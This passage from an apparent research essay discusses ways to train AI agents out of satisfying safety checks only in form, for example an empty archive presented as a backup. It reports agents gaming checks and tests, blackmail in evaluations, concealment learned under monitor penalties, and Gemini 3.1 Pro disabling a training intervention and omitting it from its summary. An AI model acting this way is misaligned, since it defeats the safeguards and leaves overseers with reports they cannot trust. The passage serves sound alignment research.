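The last set was only about a twenty-eighth as large as the one above it, and it did not resemble the tests. In its conversations, the user rather than the AI was tempted to break a rule or avoid oversight, and the AI gave advice. Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than without the training. The quality of the answers mattered much more than the subject of the conversations.

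Training on situations close to the tests also generalized poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model trained on such situations, almost never chose blackmail. But in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Similarly, an agent trained on one backup check could learn to make good backups but still satisfy confirmation checks only in form.

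A trainer could apply the method to safety checks by writing examples in which an agent explains what each requirement protects. Before sending an email, for example, the agent might tell the user that most of the 412 recipients are outside the company and that nobody can recall the message. An agent that has learned why the number of recipients matters may be more likely to look for the equivalent fact before deleting a file.

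Explaining a check's purpose would probably help least where training rewards empty compliance. Kutasov and colleagues write that they "do not claim (or believe)" that their methods would reduce the risk of learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. They found that the improvement survived later reinforcement learning, but in that training harmless behaviour was rewarded. A reward that still favours an empty archive would work against the explanation.

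Explanations may also make later training more effective. Tao and colleagues trained two versions of their test writer, one on examples that included the stronger model's reasoning and one on examples without it. The two versions performed similarly at first, writing valid tests for 39.6% and 35.4% of tasks, respectively. After reinforcement learning, the version trained with the reasoning reached 62.2% and the other 36.2%. The two sets of examples came from different models, so the reasoning may not explain the difference.

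### Reasons compared with a rule to fail

Developers can also put reasons or rules in the documents that describe how they want a model to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets a few absolute limits but mostly explains the company's thinking. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct any rule the company might have written. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes experiments in which documents that explained the values behind rules led to better behaviour in new situations than lists of rules did. Models trained only on rules tended to reinterpret them. The training documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, because including both together was not enough.

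Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a restriction. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). There are no results yet from models trained on it.

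The rule addresses a pressure that explaining the reasons for a check doesn't remove. An agent may understand what a backup is for and still believe that it has to finish the job. The closest evidence comes from instructions rather than training. When Ozer and Nti told agents to leave a contradictory test failing and report the conflict, five models that had cheated in most runs stopped cheating completely.

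But a rule to stop rather than work around a restriction may not cover empty compliance. If the restriction is "make a backup before deleting", an empty archive arguably satisfies it. The agent can recognise that it should stop only if it knows that the company wants to be able to restore the files. The rule therefore works best when the agent is also told the purpose of each check. Training on the rule would also need tasks that the agent can complete honestly, with a higher reward for completing them than for stopping. Otherwise, an agent could avoid every violation by giving up.

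### Rewarding honest reports

Even when an agent does not meet a requirement, an honest report limits the harm. A person who learns that an archive is empty can stop the deletion. Agents often leave such facts out, but specific questions can elicit them. Lynch and colleagues describe the questions that led Gemini 3.1 Pro to admit that it had disabled a training intervention. The project lead asked whether the run had used the approved files and whether the summary had left out any local changes. Gemini later wrote that the questions had "left me no room to lie by omission". This is a single transcript, and an agent more intent on hiding its work might lie in reply.

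Training could lead agents to make such admissions more often, without having to be asked the right question. OpenAI's work on confessions takes this approach, rewarding a model for admitting that it did not really meet a requirement. The reward for the report has to be separate from the reward for the task, because an agent that loses task reward by confessing has a reason not to confess. More generally, penalising violations that a monitor detects can teach a model to conceal them.

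A report of this kind is also a self-attested check, so an agent can comply with it vacuously, for example by adding "I may not have fully met the requirements" to everything it submits. The reward therefore has to depend on whether the report is true, and the trainer needs an independent way to verify that.

A simple count of true reports is a poor reward when shortfalls are rare. Suppose that the agent's compliance is empty in 100 of 1,000 training runs, and compare three ways of reporting:

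| What the agent reports | True reports, of 1,000 | Average of the two groups' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never admits a shortfall | 900 | 50% |
| Always admits one | 100 | 50% |
| Admits 80 of the 100 real shortfalls and 45 false ones | 935 | 87.5% |

If shortfalls are rare and the trainer rewards every true report equally, an agent that never admits a shortfall earns almost as much as a mostly honest one. Giving the runs with a shortfall the same total weight as the runs without one makes the honest agent's advantage much larger. It also means that an agent that always confesses earns no more than one that never does. Tao and colleagues similarly gave right and wrong repairs equal weight for their test writer.

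An honest agent will still report that its backup works if it mistakenly believes so. Asking the agent to try restoring from the backup before it reports would catch more of these cases than rewarding candour.

Rewarding admissions too generously could also weaken the agent's effort on the task itself. In a study of code repair, Tao and colleagues gave an agent extra reward for a correct repair at the first attempt. Without this bonus, first-attempt success was 66.4% instead of 68.3%, perhaps because the agent had less reason to finish the job before it received feedback. An agent that gets nearly as much reward for admitting it has no proper backup as for making one might likewise stop trying.

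### Testing the remedies on safety checks

Researchers appear to have tried only one of these remedies, rewarding tests for the faults they catch, on something close to vacuous compliance. Those experiments measured the quality of the tests, not whether an agent met a requirement without serving its purpose. The evidence for inoculation concerns broader misalignment, and the evidence for training with reasons mainly concerns blackmail and sabotage. It is still a guess whether inoculation, training with reasons, Microsoft's rule or confessions would reduce vacuous compliance with safety checks.

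Automated research may help to fill the gap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. A remedy for deception might make an agent less likely to present an empty archive as a backup, but that wouldn't show that the agent would make a real one. Before automated researchers could work on vacuous compliance directly, someone would have to provide a reliable measure of it.

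A trainer can compare remedies using a few kinds of check. The trainer could train the agent on backups and database deletions, and save confirmations and identity checks for the final test. One copy of the model would receive the usual reward for passing each check. Each of the other copies would receive one remedy, such as a reward for files that can be restored, or examples that explain the purpose of a backup. All copies should train for the same number of steps.

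The trainer would then compare how often each copy complies vacuously with the checks it trained on and with the new ones. If the rate falls only on backups and deletions, the agent has learned to satisfy better versions of those two checks. If it falls on confirmations and identity checks too, the agent has probably learned something about what checks are for. The trainer also has to record how many tasks each copy completes, because an agent that refuses every deletion would also make no empty backups.
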